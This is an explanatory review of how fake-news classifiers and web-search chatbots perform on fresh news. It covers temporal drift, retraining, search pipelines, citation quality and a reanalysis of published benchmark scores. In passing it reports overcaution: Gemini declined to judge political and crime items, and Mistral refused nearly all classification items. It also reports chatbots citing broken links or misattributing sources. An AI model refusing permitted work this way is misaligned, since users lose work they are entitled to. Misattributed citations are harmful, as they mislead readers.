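The classifier's score fell by more than a quarter when it was tested on a different year from the one it was trained on. The test years included both earlier and later ones, so this figure measures distance in time rather than ageing alone. Scores for neighbouring years were almost as high as for the training year, and only distant years had much lower scores. The researchers suspect that the drop is due more to changes in which publishers the collection covers than to changes in how they write.

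DeBERTa's performance didn't drop on COVID-19 news, which is surprising because the pandemic brought many new words and claims. This is presumably because each publisher wrote about the virus much as it had written about everything else. The result is encouraging for a system that judges publishers, but it is weak evidence that a classifier can judge individual claims, because the study's labels don't record whether any particular article about the virus was true.

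Verma's results fit this explanation. When DistilBERT was trained on the earlier ISOT articles and tested on the later ones, its F1 was 0.992, almost as high as on the random split. Reuters wrote in the same style throughout. A split by date, often recommended as the realistic test, reveals ageing only if the useful cues change over the period.

Other studies do find that performance drops over time. According to *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), Stepanova and Ross showed in 2023 that misinformation detectors using both text and images did worse on later data than on a random split. They found that most of the loss was on the rarer labels, where overall accuracy tends to hide it.

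A classifier can stay accurate on unfamiliar data, though. *E-CaTCH* (2025) presents a detector for posts with text and images that kept 88% to 90% accuracy when its developers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, including from a general Reddit collection to one about COVID-19. That is far better than Verma's transfer from ISOT to LIAR. However, these tests aren't designed to measure what happens as news moves on.

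### What retraining can recover

Developers can update a classifier rather than leave it frozen for years, since the computing is quick and cheap. Raza and colleagues trained each of their BERT-type models in under 45 minutes, and Roumeliotis and colleagues spent $6.52 fine-tuning GPT-4o mini.

Regular retraining helps when new labels keep arriving. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a BERT classifier that predicted how users would engage with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. The classifier got gradually worse over 52 weeks when it was trained only once, but stayed much steadier when it was retrained every three months on all the data so far. Forum users supply the labels by responding or not responding, whereas somebody has to investigate a news story to label it.

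Evidence from news is less encouraging. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) used false statements that the Brazilian fact-checking group Aos Fatos had identified in videos and speeches of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president. The researchers retrained two classifiers every month, either on the previous six months or on all earlier data, and tested them on the following month. Macro-F1 varied between about 0.5 and 0.8. Because fewer than 1% of the segments contained a false statement, a program that never flagged anything would also score about 0.5. Every version got worse in the second half of 2022, when Bolsonaro was campaigning for re-election and the number of false claims rose sharply. Even monthly retraining on all earlier data didn't prevent this decline, although the task covered only one speaker and professional fact-checks of his statements were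 already available.

New training can also make a classifier worse at what it already does well. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) updated a BERT classifier that detects "pink slime", low-quality stories from sites posing as local newspapers, to handle versions reworded by LLMs. The classifier's F1 fell by 3% when the updates used only new material, and by 1% when they mixed in older examples. That loss is small if updates are occasional, but developers who retrain every week would need to watch for it.

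Getting the labels is harder. The eight reviewers in Raza's team needed four weeks to go through 10,000 articles, even though they started from GPT-4's suggestions. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that checkers also often need context that doesn't exist yet while a story is breaking.

Labelling publishers instead of articles avoids the wait, because an article from a known outlet gets its label as soon as it appears. A classifier trained on such labels can be up to date on topics and names. But it learns to recognise unreliable outlets, so it is little help in judging a false report in a respectable newspaper or a true one from an unknown account.

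Some researchers try to work with very few labels. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) treats fake news as a chronological series of events. For each event, the system updates itself on a few labeled items before judging the rest. This could be useful in a long-running story such as a war or an epidemic, where early fact-checks may help with the hundreds of similar posts that follow. But the method needs some items from the event that have already been fact-checked, and in the first hours there are usually none.

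Labels can also turn out to be wrong. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it, but on 27 May 2021 it changed its policy and allowed them (Lu and Setiawan, 2026, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*). A classifier trained on the 2020 decisions would have kept labeling the claim false until somebody corrected the old labels and retrained it.

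The Musk headline had no label to train on until Snopes published its fact-check. A classifier retrained that night might have recognised the same wording when it reappeared in May, but by then a search engine could also have found the Snopes article.

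## How a chatbot with web search reaches a verdict

A chatbot with web search could have judged the Musk headline on the day it appeared, because it looks for evidence of the event and needs no label to learn from. It works in several steps, and a mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. Companies publish few details about these steps. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, was surprised to find no explanation of how Anthropic's new search tool for its chatbot Claude worked. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' announcements and from research systems with published code.

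### From the headline to the pages

A language model can only produce text. As OpenAI explained when it introduced its first browsing tool in March 2023, another program has to carry out any instructions in that text. To search, the model writes a query in a format that this program recognises. The program sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model may then request another search or a whole page, or begin its answer.

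The model must first choose whether to search. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) says that ChatGPT chooses based on the question, though a user can force a search by clicking an icon. If it doesn't search, it answers as a static model would, and would probably call the Musk headline false even if Disney had sold ABC last week. Such an answer normally has no links, which is the easiest way to spot it.

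Since 7 October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still using tools and then add what else it finds, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Someone who reads only the opening lines could come away with a verdict that the search later overturns.

The chatbot next writes a search query. The headline is often a poor query because the pages that match its wording most closely are likely to be copies of the story. A search for the owner of ABC would be more useful because it would bring up Disney's website. To measure how much the query matters, Wu and colleagues changed only the query in ZoFia, their search-based system. They ran it on celebrity stories from GossipCop with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

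| Query | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main names in the story, all required | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Main names, any one enough | 64.9% | 52.3% |
| A sentence stating the story's main claim | 66.7% | 48.8% |
| No search | 62.7% | 50.9% |

Searching for the claim itself raised accuracy by four points but slightly lowered F1, compared with no search. These results come from one dataset and a 2025 model. Current chatbots, unlike ZoFia, can also search again when the first results are poor.

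The search engine then ranks the results, so the chatbot depends on the search provider's judgement of what is relevant and reliable. OpenAI's 2023 browsing tool used Microsoft's Bing, and OpenAI said it was inheriting Microsoft's work on source reliability. ChatGPT search, which replaced that tool in 2024, uses outside search providers and material supplied directly by partner publishers. Grok searches posts on X as well as web pages, according to its developer, xAI, so when it checks a rumour spreading on X, its evidence may include posts repeating that rumour.

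A search result usually consists of a title, an address and a few lines of text called a snippet. Reading the page is a separate step. Developers who build on Claude got a search tool in May 2025, but Anthropic (2025) did not add a tool that fetches the content of any page they choose until 10 September. A model that reads only the snippets can misjudge a claim because fact-checks normally quote the claim before rejecting it. A snippet from PolitiFact's article might contain only the Musk headline.

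Some pages are also closed to chatbots. OpenAI's 2023 browser followed websites' rules against automated visitors and showed the user the message "click failed" when a page was off limits. The model then has to rely on the snippet or on another site's version of the story.

### Memory against retrieved pages

By this point the model has two sources of knowledge. One is its memory, meaning whatever its weights retain from training. This covers an enormous range of subjects but stops at the training cutoff, and the model generally can't tell where any particular item came from. The other is the retrieved text, which can be minutes old and has a known source but may be wrong or out of date. Both influence each word the model writes, and it doesn't look them up separately and compare them.

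With fresh news, a model's memory usually holds nothing about the event itself, so memory and search results are most likely to conflict over background facts, such as who owns a company or holds an office. On 22 April 2024, a model's memory would have listed Disney as the owner of ABC, while a search might have returned the Love Style post naming Musk as the owner. Memory was right, but if Disney had really sold the network, the conflict would have looked much the same and memory would have been wrong. A model that always followed its memory would reject real changes, and one that always followed retrieved pages would accept any hoax with a web page. To do better, it has to consider who published each page and who else would have reported the event.

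Wu and colleagues argue that a single LLM often fails to do this. It settles on a view early and then looks for reasons to keep it. It also tends to treat finding search results about a story as evidence that the story is true. Citing a 2024 study by Hexiang Tan and others, they say this gets much worse when the retrieved text is irrelevant or contradictory.

In one example, researchers gave DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese open model, a set of search results and a gossip article claiming that the actors Jamie Foxx and Katie Holmes were about to marry in Paris, and had it reason step by step. The results confirmed that the two had a long and private relationship, but also included a denial of the engagement from Foxx's representative. The model treated the relationship as evidence of the wedding and concluded that the article was true.

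The search had found evidence that disproved the claim, but the model gave it too little weight. Instead, the wrong part of the retrieved text prevailed over any conflicting information in the model's memory. The developers of a competing method chose this example, so it shows that the error happens but not how often, and newer models may well make it less often. Still, a page's presence in the search results doesn't show that it influenced the verdict.

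### Citations

Search-enabled chatbots attach links to their verdicts so that readers can check them. But a link may be broken, or the page may not support the sentence beside it. In an early Columbia Journalism Review test of 200 prompts, Grok cited the original article correctly nine times, and 102 of its links led to error pages.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes similar trouble with Microsoft's Copilot, which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai audited in the run-up to Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot relied heavily on professional news outlets and rarely repeated deliberate disinformation, but it summarised many of the articles wrongly or credited them to the wrong source. Misinformation in its answers came mostly from those errors. Yang also cites an experiment by Li and Aral, who found that citations made people trust an answer more whether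 or not they were valid, so a bad link may do more harm than no link.

Yang's own study looked at which sites the chatbots cite, using data from AI Search Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave about 65,000 answers there with 366,087 citations. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and about 10% were to social media. The questions covered many topics, so these figures describe the models' general citation habits, not how they check news.

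| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Most cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

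Models from different companies cited quite different outlets. On a scale where 1 means identical citation habits, two models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and two from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. The choice of chatbot therefore affects which outlets a verdict relies on, and much of that has little to do with the question. Yang couldn't identify the cause from outside the companies, but OpenAI's contracts probably explain part of it. Eight of the ten outlets that its models cited most, including Reuters, the Associated Press and the Financial Times, belong to publishers that OpenAI named as partners when it launched ChatGPT search. Those eight received about 53% of its models' news citations. Reuters received 1.5% of the news citations from Perplexity's models.

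Yang calls the political pattern a pronounced liberal bias. The scores are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter. Between 73% and 85% of the news citations went to outlets in the centre, but right-leaning outlets hardly appear, which matters for a claim that only they have covered.

Relying on a few large news agencies works better for some claims than for others. The absence of a Reuters report is strong evidence against a claim that a television network has been sold, but very weak evidence against a claim that a small-town mayor has resigned.

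User preferences give the companies little reason to improve their chatbots' choice of sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people tended to pick the longer answer, and neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets had a significant effect on their choice.

### When each chatbot gained search

The main chatbots gained web search at very different times, so whether a published test included any of these steps depends on when the researchers ran it.

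| Chatbot | First live information | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, then called Bard | Announced 6 February 2023 | Trusted testers first, then the public |
| ChatGPT | 23 March 2023, for users from a waiting list | 27 September 2023 for Plus subscribers, 16 December 2024 for all logged-in users |
| Grok | 3 November 2023, from X | Web search by 12 December 2024 |
| Claude | 20 March 2025, for paying users in the United States | 27 May 2025 on all plans worldwide |

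Google unveiled Bard in February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*), and Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* describes it as drawing on information from the web from the start. The next day, 7 February, Microsoft presented a version of Bing with ChatGPT built in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024). In September 2023, Google announced a way for Bard users to double-check its answers (Pinsky, 2023, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*).

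OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers web browsing as a trial feature in May 2023, but switched it off on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a page on request. Browsing returned on 27 September, so anyone who tested ChatGPT that August was testing a static model that could not browse the web.

Grok had access to live information from its launch, but xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) mentions only X as the source. When xAI opened Grok to everyone on X in December 2024, it described web search and citations as recent additions.

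Claude was the last of these chatbots to get web search, almost exactly two years after ChatGPT's first trial of it. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced the feature for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same day, Willison wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could already search, and that this had been one of the main reasons to keep using them. Any test of Claude from 2023 or 2024 therefore tested a model that could not search the web, unless the researchers built a search tool for it.

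Even after these dates, readers can't tell from a model's name whether it could search the web. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, a connection for other programs, where search is a separate tool that they have to request. So the same model can have search in the app but not in an experiment.

### A pipeline in place of a chatbot

In a plain chatbot, one model writes the search query, reads the results and gives the verdict. Researchers have also built pipelines that fix these steps in advance and divide them among several LLM sessions, still without training on labelled news. ZoFia is a good example because its developers, Wu and colleagues, describe every stage.

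It begins by choosing what to search for. A small BERT model marks the names of people, places and organisations in the news item, and ZoFia scores the importance of each one:

salience = sim(name, nearby sentences) × sim(nearby sentences, whole item)

Here sim measures how close two pieces of text are in meaning. The nearby sentences are the one that contains the name and its neighbour on each side. A name scores highly if it is central to its passage and the passage is central to the story. ZoFia takes the highest-scoring name first and chooses each further name by

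score = λ × salience − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest name already chosen.

The subtraction stops ZoFia from picking both "Elon Musk" and "Musk". The weight λ is about 0.9 for the second name and 0.5 for the seventh, so variety counts for more as the list grows. ZoFia stops adding names when the best remaining score is at most half the previous one. In the developers' trials, F1 held steady up to six names and fell sharply after that. The Musk headline would probably yield "Elon Musk", "The View" and "ABC".

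ZoFia then searches the web for pages that contain all the names and looks up each name in Wikipedia. It takes at most ten web results and keeps only the summary and snippet of each. It excludes news sites to avoid collecting copies of the same report. This is a drawback for fresh news, because ZoFia can't detect that no reputable outlet has reported the Musk story.

Several sessions of the same LLM then take different roles. A "linguist" examines the wording, and a subject "expert" uses the Wikipedia text to look for faulty logic and departures from common sense. Another session extracts the main claim and two to four smaller ones, and a "verifier" labels each as supported, refuted or lacking evidence, using only the web results. It is instructed to assume that those results are reliable, which is dangerous when they are not.

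Finally, one session argues that the news is real and another that it is fake. Each has to rebut the other's last argument before making a new one. After every round, a "judge" session rules the news real or fake or asks for another round, up to a maximum of five. This forces the system to consider evidence against its first impression. In the Foxx and Holmes case, the session arguing "fake" repeatedly cited the representative's denial, and the judge ruled the story fake.

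Wu and colleagues compared ZoFia with other zero-shot systems and with few-shot ones, which learn from a few labelled examples. The scores are percentages, and all the zero-shot systems in the table run on DeepSeek-v3.

| System | Type | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop accuracy | GossipCop F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoFia | Zero-shot | 91.5 | 87.9 | 79.0 | 61.2 |
| DKFND | Few-shot | 87.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 55.2 |
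| ARG | Few-shot | 74.0 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 42.3 |
| Auto-CoT | Zero-shot | 89.7 | 73.7 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| FactAgent | Zero-shot | 80.6 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| ReAct with search | Zero-shot | 74.7 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3 alone | Zero-shot | 79.0 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 28.2 |

ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and searching, is the method closest to a plain chatbot with search. ZoFia was 17 points more accurate than ReAct on political news and five points more accurate on celebrity news, but DKFND, which uses labelled examples, was more accurate than ZoFia on celebrity news.

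The F1 scores reported for DeepSeek-v3 without ZoFia are too low, so they exaggerate ZoFia's advantage. With two labels and an accuracy of a, macro-F1 must be at least a ÷ (1 + a). DeepSeek-v3's 79.0% accuracy on political news therefore implies a macro-F1 of at least 44.1%, but the paper reports 40.2%. The celebrity score is even further below its minimum. Perhaps the average included an extra label for unanswered items. Accuracy is the safer comparison. ZoFia raised DeepSeek-v3's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on political news and 18 on celebrity news, but raised the accuracy of the weaker GPT-4o mini by only about two points on each.

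Much of the improvement came from the division of labour rather than from search. On celebrity news, ZoFia was 71.4% accurate without retrieval, ten points better than DeepSeek-v3 alone. Removing the verifier left accuracy almost unchanged at 79.2%, but keeping it without web results lowered accuracy to 71.7%, so a verifier without search results may be worse than no verifier.

To stop ZoFia from copying published verdicts, the developers set its search cutoff to the day before each item's publication and blocked PolitiFact, Snopes and GossipCop. They couldn't apply these limits to what the model had learned in training. The dataset paper dates from 2020 and DeepSeek-v3 from 2024, so the model's training data may have included some of these stories and their debunkings. The developers say they couldn't test ZoFia on the most recent news for lack of up-to-date public datasets.

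Some pipelines retrieve material without searching the web. *MRAFnd* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles images as well as text. For each item, the system finds the five most similar articles in a stored collection of unlabelled news. An LLM reads them in order and then in reverse, noting signs of fakery, and two further sessions use these notes to judge the item. If the two disagree, a third decides. The idea is that hoaxes reuse old tricks, such as a misleading caption on a photo of a rally. The system is closer to a classifier than to a chatbot with search, because it compares an item with earlier news and can't check whether the event took place.

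MRAFnd had a macro-F1 of 72.5% on GossipCop and ZoFia had 61.2%, but this doesn't show that MRAFnd is the better system. Both papers also tested FactAgent on GossipCop, and its macro-F1 was 70.2% in Zhang's comparison but 56.2% in Wu's, although its accuracy was similar in both. Differences in the data, the underlying model or the way F1 is averaged can evidently shift a score by more than the gap between MRAFnd and ZoFia.

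## Classifiers and chatbots tested on the same news

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare, so a fair test gives both kinds of system the same items and scores them by the same rule. Few researchers have done this. The most direct attempt is by Xu and Li, from September 2024. It tested chatbots that are now several generations old, so its results can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

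### The test of September 2024

Xu and Li labelled 335 items from 2023 and 2024, 280 as fake and 55 as real, partly by software and partly by hand. Most are one sentence long, and the set covers eight subjects. The items include claims that American football referees had ejected five players for kneeling during the national anthem and that Israel had accidentally voted for Palestine at the UN Security Council.

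The three static models that judged these items were two classifiers and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developers of the first classifier, MDFEND (2021), trained RoBERTa on posts from the Chinese network Weibo in nine subject areas so that it could handle many kinds of news. The second, by Segura-Bedmar and Alonso-Bartolome, was trained on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts with pictures. It can combine text with images, but Xu and Li used only text.

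The four chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Xu and Li counted "highly likely to be fake" as a "fake" verdict and "I don't know" as a failure.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 0.837 | 0.492 | 0.641 | 0.557 |
| Fakeddit classifier | 0.870 | 0.573 | 0.735 | 0.644 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.861 | 0.550 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
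| GPT-4o | 0.946 | 0.897 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.949 | 0.888 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.875 | 0.590 | 0.787 | 0.675 |

MDFEND's accuracy of 0.837 is about the same as the 0.836 that a program would get by always answering "fake". The Fakeddit classifier scored three points higher than that program, Gemini scored four points higher, and Llama scored 11 points higher. The chatbots' advantage looks much larger in F1 scores, where GPT-4o is 26 points ahead of the best static model and even Claude is 18 points ahead, but most of Claude's lead and some of GPT-4o's come from a difference in how the scores were averaged.

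### Two result tables, two averages

Xu and Li published the static models' scores in one table and the chatbots' in another. They didn't state which label or average the precision, recall and F1 figures refer to, but readers can work this out from the accuracy figures.

MDFEND's recall of 0.641 can't be its recall for fake news, because it would then have caught only about 180 of the 280 fakes. Even with every real item right, it would have had at most 235 correct answers out of 335, an accuracy of 0.70, but its accuracy was 0.837. A macro average doesn't fit either, because a macro recall of 0.641 at that accuracy would give a macro precision of about 0.69, and the published precision is 0.492.

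Recall for the real label does fit if the test had 53 real and 278 fake items, a total of 331, which is four fewer than the paper describes. MDFEND would then have recognised 34 of the 53 real items and wrongly called 35 fakes real. The resulting precision (34/69), recall (34/53) and accuracy (277/331) all match the published figures within rounding error. The figures for the other two static models also fit a test of these 331 items.

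GPT-4o's row is different. If its precision of 0.897 and recall of 0.909 were for the real label, it would have made about 11 mistakes and had an accuracy of 0.967. If they were for the fake label, it would have made about 54 mistakes and had an accuracy of 0.84. The published accuracy, 0.946, lies between the two. Macro averages fit if GPT-4o judged 270 of the 280 fakes and 47 of the 55 real items correctly:

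- recall: (270/280 + 47/55) ÷ 2 = 0.909
- precision: (270/278 + 47/57) ÷ 2 = 0.898
- F1: (0.968 + 0.839) ÷ 2 = 0.903
- accuracy: 317/335 = 0.946

The rows for Claude and Llama are also macro averages. Gemini's row is in the chatbot table too, but it gives scores for the real label, as the static models' rows do.

With the counts below, every model can be scored in the same way. Xu and Li did not report these counts, which are reconstructed from the published figures.

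| Model | Fake items right | Real items right | F1, real label | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 243 of 278 | 34 of 53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Fakeddit classifier | 249 of 278 | 39 of 53 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 247 of 278 | 38 of 53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 270 of 280 | 47 of 55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 278 of 280 | 31 of 55 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 266 of 280 | 52 of 55 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
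| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 149 of 167 | 26 of 33 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's lead over the Fakeddit classifier falls from 26 points to 19 on the real label, or to 12 on macro-F1. Claude's lead falls from 18 points to about five or six. All four chatbots still outperform all three static models, but Gemini and Claude do so only narrowly.

In the reconstructed counts, Claude's weakness was with real news, though Xu and Li took its low recall as a sign that it might miss some fake news. It missed two of the 280 fake items, fewer than any other model, and got 24 of the 55 real items wrong. Some of those 24 answers may have been "I don't know", which Xu and Li scored as a failure, but they were still failures to recognize real news.

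This kind of error is hard to see in a test where 84% of the items are fake. About 92% of Claude's "fake" verdicts were right on these items. Grok's verdicts suggest that half the posts people ask it about are true. With that mix and the same error rates, only about 69% of Claude's "fake" verdicts would be right, compared with about 95% of Llama's.

Gemini's score leaves out politics and crime. Xu and Li gave it no score in those subjects because it often declined to judge the items, replying that it couldn't help with elections and political figures and suggesting a Google search. Its overall figures fit 175 correct answers out of 200, and the other 135 items in the test were presumably the ones on politics and crime. If Xu and Li had treated refusals as they treated "I don't know", Gemini's accuracy would have been 175 out of 335, or 52%.

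### What the result can support

The test had only 55 real items, so chance matters a good deal in the results for real news. Claude recognised 31 of them (56%), with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 69%. The interval is 74% to 92% for GPT-4o and 60% to 84% for the Fakeddit classifier, so those two intervals overlap. Estimates of overall accuracy are more precise because they use all the items, with intervals of 92% to 97% for GPT-4o and 83% to 90% for the classifier. GPT-4o and Llama can't be ranked because they differ by one correct answer.

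Xu and Li also report F1 scores by subject, which are even less reliable. GPT-4o scores a perfect 1.000 for crime and for entertainment but 0.769 for politics, and Gemini scores 0.444 for international affairs. The 55 real items are spread over eight subjects, an average of about seven each, so misclassifying a single real item could lower a perfect real-label F1 by eight points.

The choice of classifiers is a bigger problem than the sample size. Xu and Li wanted models that needed no further training and whose developers had released usable code, so they chose one classifier trained on Chinese social media and another trained on Reddit posts with pictures. They don't explain how MDFEND handled English headlines. The test included no classifier trained on recent English fact-checks, although training one would have taken little computing. A newsroom choosing between the two approaches in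 2024 could have fine-tuned RoBERTa on PolitiFact's ratings up to the end of 2022 and tested it on later news. That classifier might have done better or worse than the two in the table.

Xu and Li attribute the static models' results to the models' age. They write that these models did well on older datasets and got worse on recent news, but they publish no scores on older news. Other researchers have measured such drops, so this one may be real, but a Chinese training set and the lack of images could explain the classifiers' weak scores in this test just as well.

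Xu and Li also give no evidence that the chatbots searched the web. They describe all four as having online access but report no queries, links or cited pages for any of them. Claude didn't gain web search until March 2025, so it must have answered from memory. Meta releases Llama as a set of weights, which can't reach the web unless an application supplies a search tool, and Xu and Li don't mention one.

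The closest evidence that GPT-4o searched the web is its reply to a claim that a US appeals court had just ruled COVID-19 vaccine mandates unconstitutional. GPT-4o called the claim false or misleading, citing a lack of recent rulings, an oversimplified account of the law and no support from credible sources. Those reasons could have come from a search, but a model without search can write the same thing about any doubtful legal headline.

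If neither Llama nor Claude could search the web, the most accurate model in the test had no access to the news it was judging. Their advantage over GPT-3.5 would then come from newer training data and greater general ability. Any chatbot that did search could have found published fact-checks. The test does show that three of the best chatbots of mid-2024 judged these claims more accurately than two off-the-shelf classifiers that had not been adapted to the task.

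### A search tool against a classifier trained for the job

Li, Zhang and Malthouse (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection*, avoided two of these weaknesses. They trained their classifiers on the same collections that supplied the test items, and they built the search step themselves, so it certainly took place. Their system, FactAgent, runs on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already being superseded when the paper appeared. It runs each headline through separate checks, called tools, for sensational phrasing, bad grammar, conflicts with common sense and, for political news only, partisan slant. Another tool assesses the website that published the story, and another uses a search engine to look for reports that conflict with the headline. The LLM then goes through a checklist and decides whether the news is true.

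The researchers also scored most of the tools separately, so a fine-tuned BERT can be compared with a zero-shot LLM that had only a search tool. The scores are macro-F1 on 100 items from each of three collections.

| System | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, plain question | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Search tool only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
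| Phrasing tool only | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Common-sense tool only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| FactAgent, all tools | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

BERT beat the search tool by seven points on PolitiFact and 13 on GossipCop, while the search tool beat BERT by nine on Snopes. With 100 items, each score could be off by eight or nine points in either direction, so only the GossipCop gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

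BERT's lead on the first two collections probably owes a lot to the headlines' wording. It was trained on 783 headlines from PolitiFact and 6,470 from GossipCop, and the test headlines came from the same sources. The phrasing tool, which looks nothing up, came within two points of BERT on PolitiFact, so sensational language was evidently a good guide to the label there, and a classifier can learn that easily.

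Li and colleagues suggest that celebrity rumours confused the search tool because many sites repeat the same rumour. Another cause seems to be that the tool looked for reports that contradicted the headline, and when it found none, the checklist counted that in the headline's favour. In one worked example, FactAgent found no article that contradicted a USA Today headline about the 20th anniversary of "That '70s Show" and correctly counted this as evidence that the headline was true. But on 22 April 2024 the tool would also have found nothing that contradicted the Musk headline, and the checklist would have counted that in the hoax's favour.

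The search tool may have beaten BERT on Snopes partly because it could look up the verdicts. For PolitiFact and GossipCop, Li and colleagues limited the search to pages that existed when each story appeared. They could not do this for the Snopes items, which came without web addresses or dates, so the search could return Snopes's own article on the claim, including its verdict. BERT had no access to those articles, and its score of 0.63 suggests that the wording of Snopes claims reveals little about whether they are true. The paper does not separate the effect of leaked verdicts from that of uninformative wording.

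FactAgent with all its tools beat BERT on every collection, by three, four and 12 points, but it also had more information. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, it received each story's website and publication date, while BERT saw only the headline. FactAgent could also consult a database of sites that had published verified real or fake news, which is a form of labelled data even though the LLM wasn't trained on it. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for FactAgent on GossipCop, but Zhang's and Wu's teams got 0.70 and 0.56 when they ran it for their own comparisons.

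Users of a plain chatbot don't choose which checks it runs, so it matters how an LLM chooses them. Li and colleagues let gpt-3.5-turbo pick from the same tools. It favoured the ones that examine wording and often ignored the website, even though it had the address. Its scores fell on GossipCop, stayed about the same on PolitiFact and rose slightly on Snopes. Newer models plan much better, but nobody has repeated this experiment with one.

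### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models without search

Two further studies compare fine-tuned and zero-shot models when neither can look anything up. The fine-tuned models did far better, but much of their advantage depends on how the researchers built the tests.

In *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) used two LLMs, GLM and Llama, to turn articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop into about 171,000 new ones, 129,085 labelled fake and 41,706 legitimate. They then asked LLMs to label news items legitimate or fake in one word. They also fine-tuned three of the smaller LLMs on 32,000 articles and trained DeBERTa and other BERT-type models on the same material.

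| Model | Accuracy, GLM-written set | Accuracy, Llama-written set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 42% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 56% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, zero-shot | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, fine-tuned | 91% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 91% | 95% |

Fine-tuning raised the two small LLMs' scores by 26 to 37 points, bringing them level with DeBERTa. Mistral 7B scored 1% on the GLM-written set because it refused to classify almost all of the items.

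The zero-shot scores are suspiciously low. Always choosing the more common label would score 74% on the GLM-written set and 77% on the other, higher than any zero-shot model scored. GPT-4o's recall was 0.48 for one label and 0.25 for the other, while random guessing would get 0.50 for both.

The column headings for the two labels in the results have probably been swapped. Accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by how common each label is. On the GLM-written set, the fine-tuned Llama's recalls of 0.933 and 0.868 and its accuracy of 0.916 imply that 74% of the test articles were "legitimate". But 74% of the articles that GLM wrote (64,235 of 86,551) are fake. The same calculation for the Llama-written set gives 77%, which is again the share of fakes. If the swap also affected how the researchers scored the LLMs' one-word answers, GPT-4o's true accuracy was about 58%, assuming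 it answered every question. The fine-tuned models' accuracy wouldn't change, because they learned whichever labels they were given.

Even with that corrected, the test isn't a good measure of how well a model judges truth. One of Wang's four methods for generating fake news was to have an LLM rewrite a legitimate article in a sensational or emotional tone without changing its content. These true stories were labeled "fake", so a classifier that had learned to spot the tone would do better on them than a model that checked the facts.

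The classifiers also did poorly on news from a different kind of author. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the machine-written articles and tested them on the human-written GossipCop originals, no model was more than 52.3% accurate. In the opposite direction, none reached 50%. Accuracy fell from above 90% to about the level of guessing when the type of author changed, even though the subject matter stayed the same.

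The other study, *Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing classifiers on fresh news. The researchers sorted the events in two collections of Twitter rumours, Pheme and Twitter16, by date. They trained classifiers on the earlier events, then tested both the classifiers and zero-shot LLMs on the later ones. On Pheme, RoBERTa's accuracy was 71.4%, while the best zero-shot LLM, Llama 3 8B, scored 53.5%. On Twitter16, RoBERTa scored 64.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 58.3%. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised the LLMs to about 62% on Twitter16 but left them at 55% or less on Pheme.

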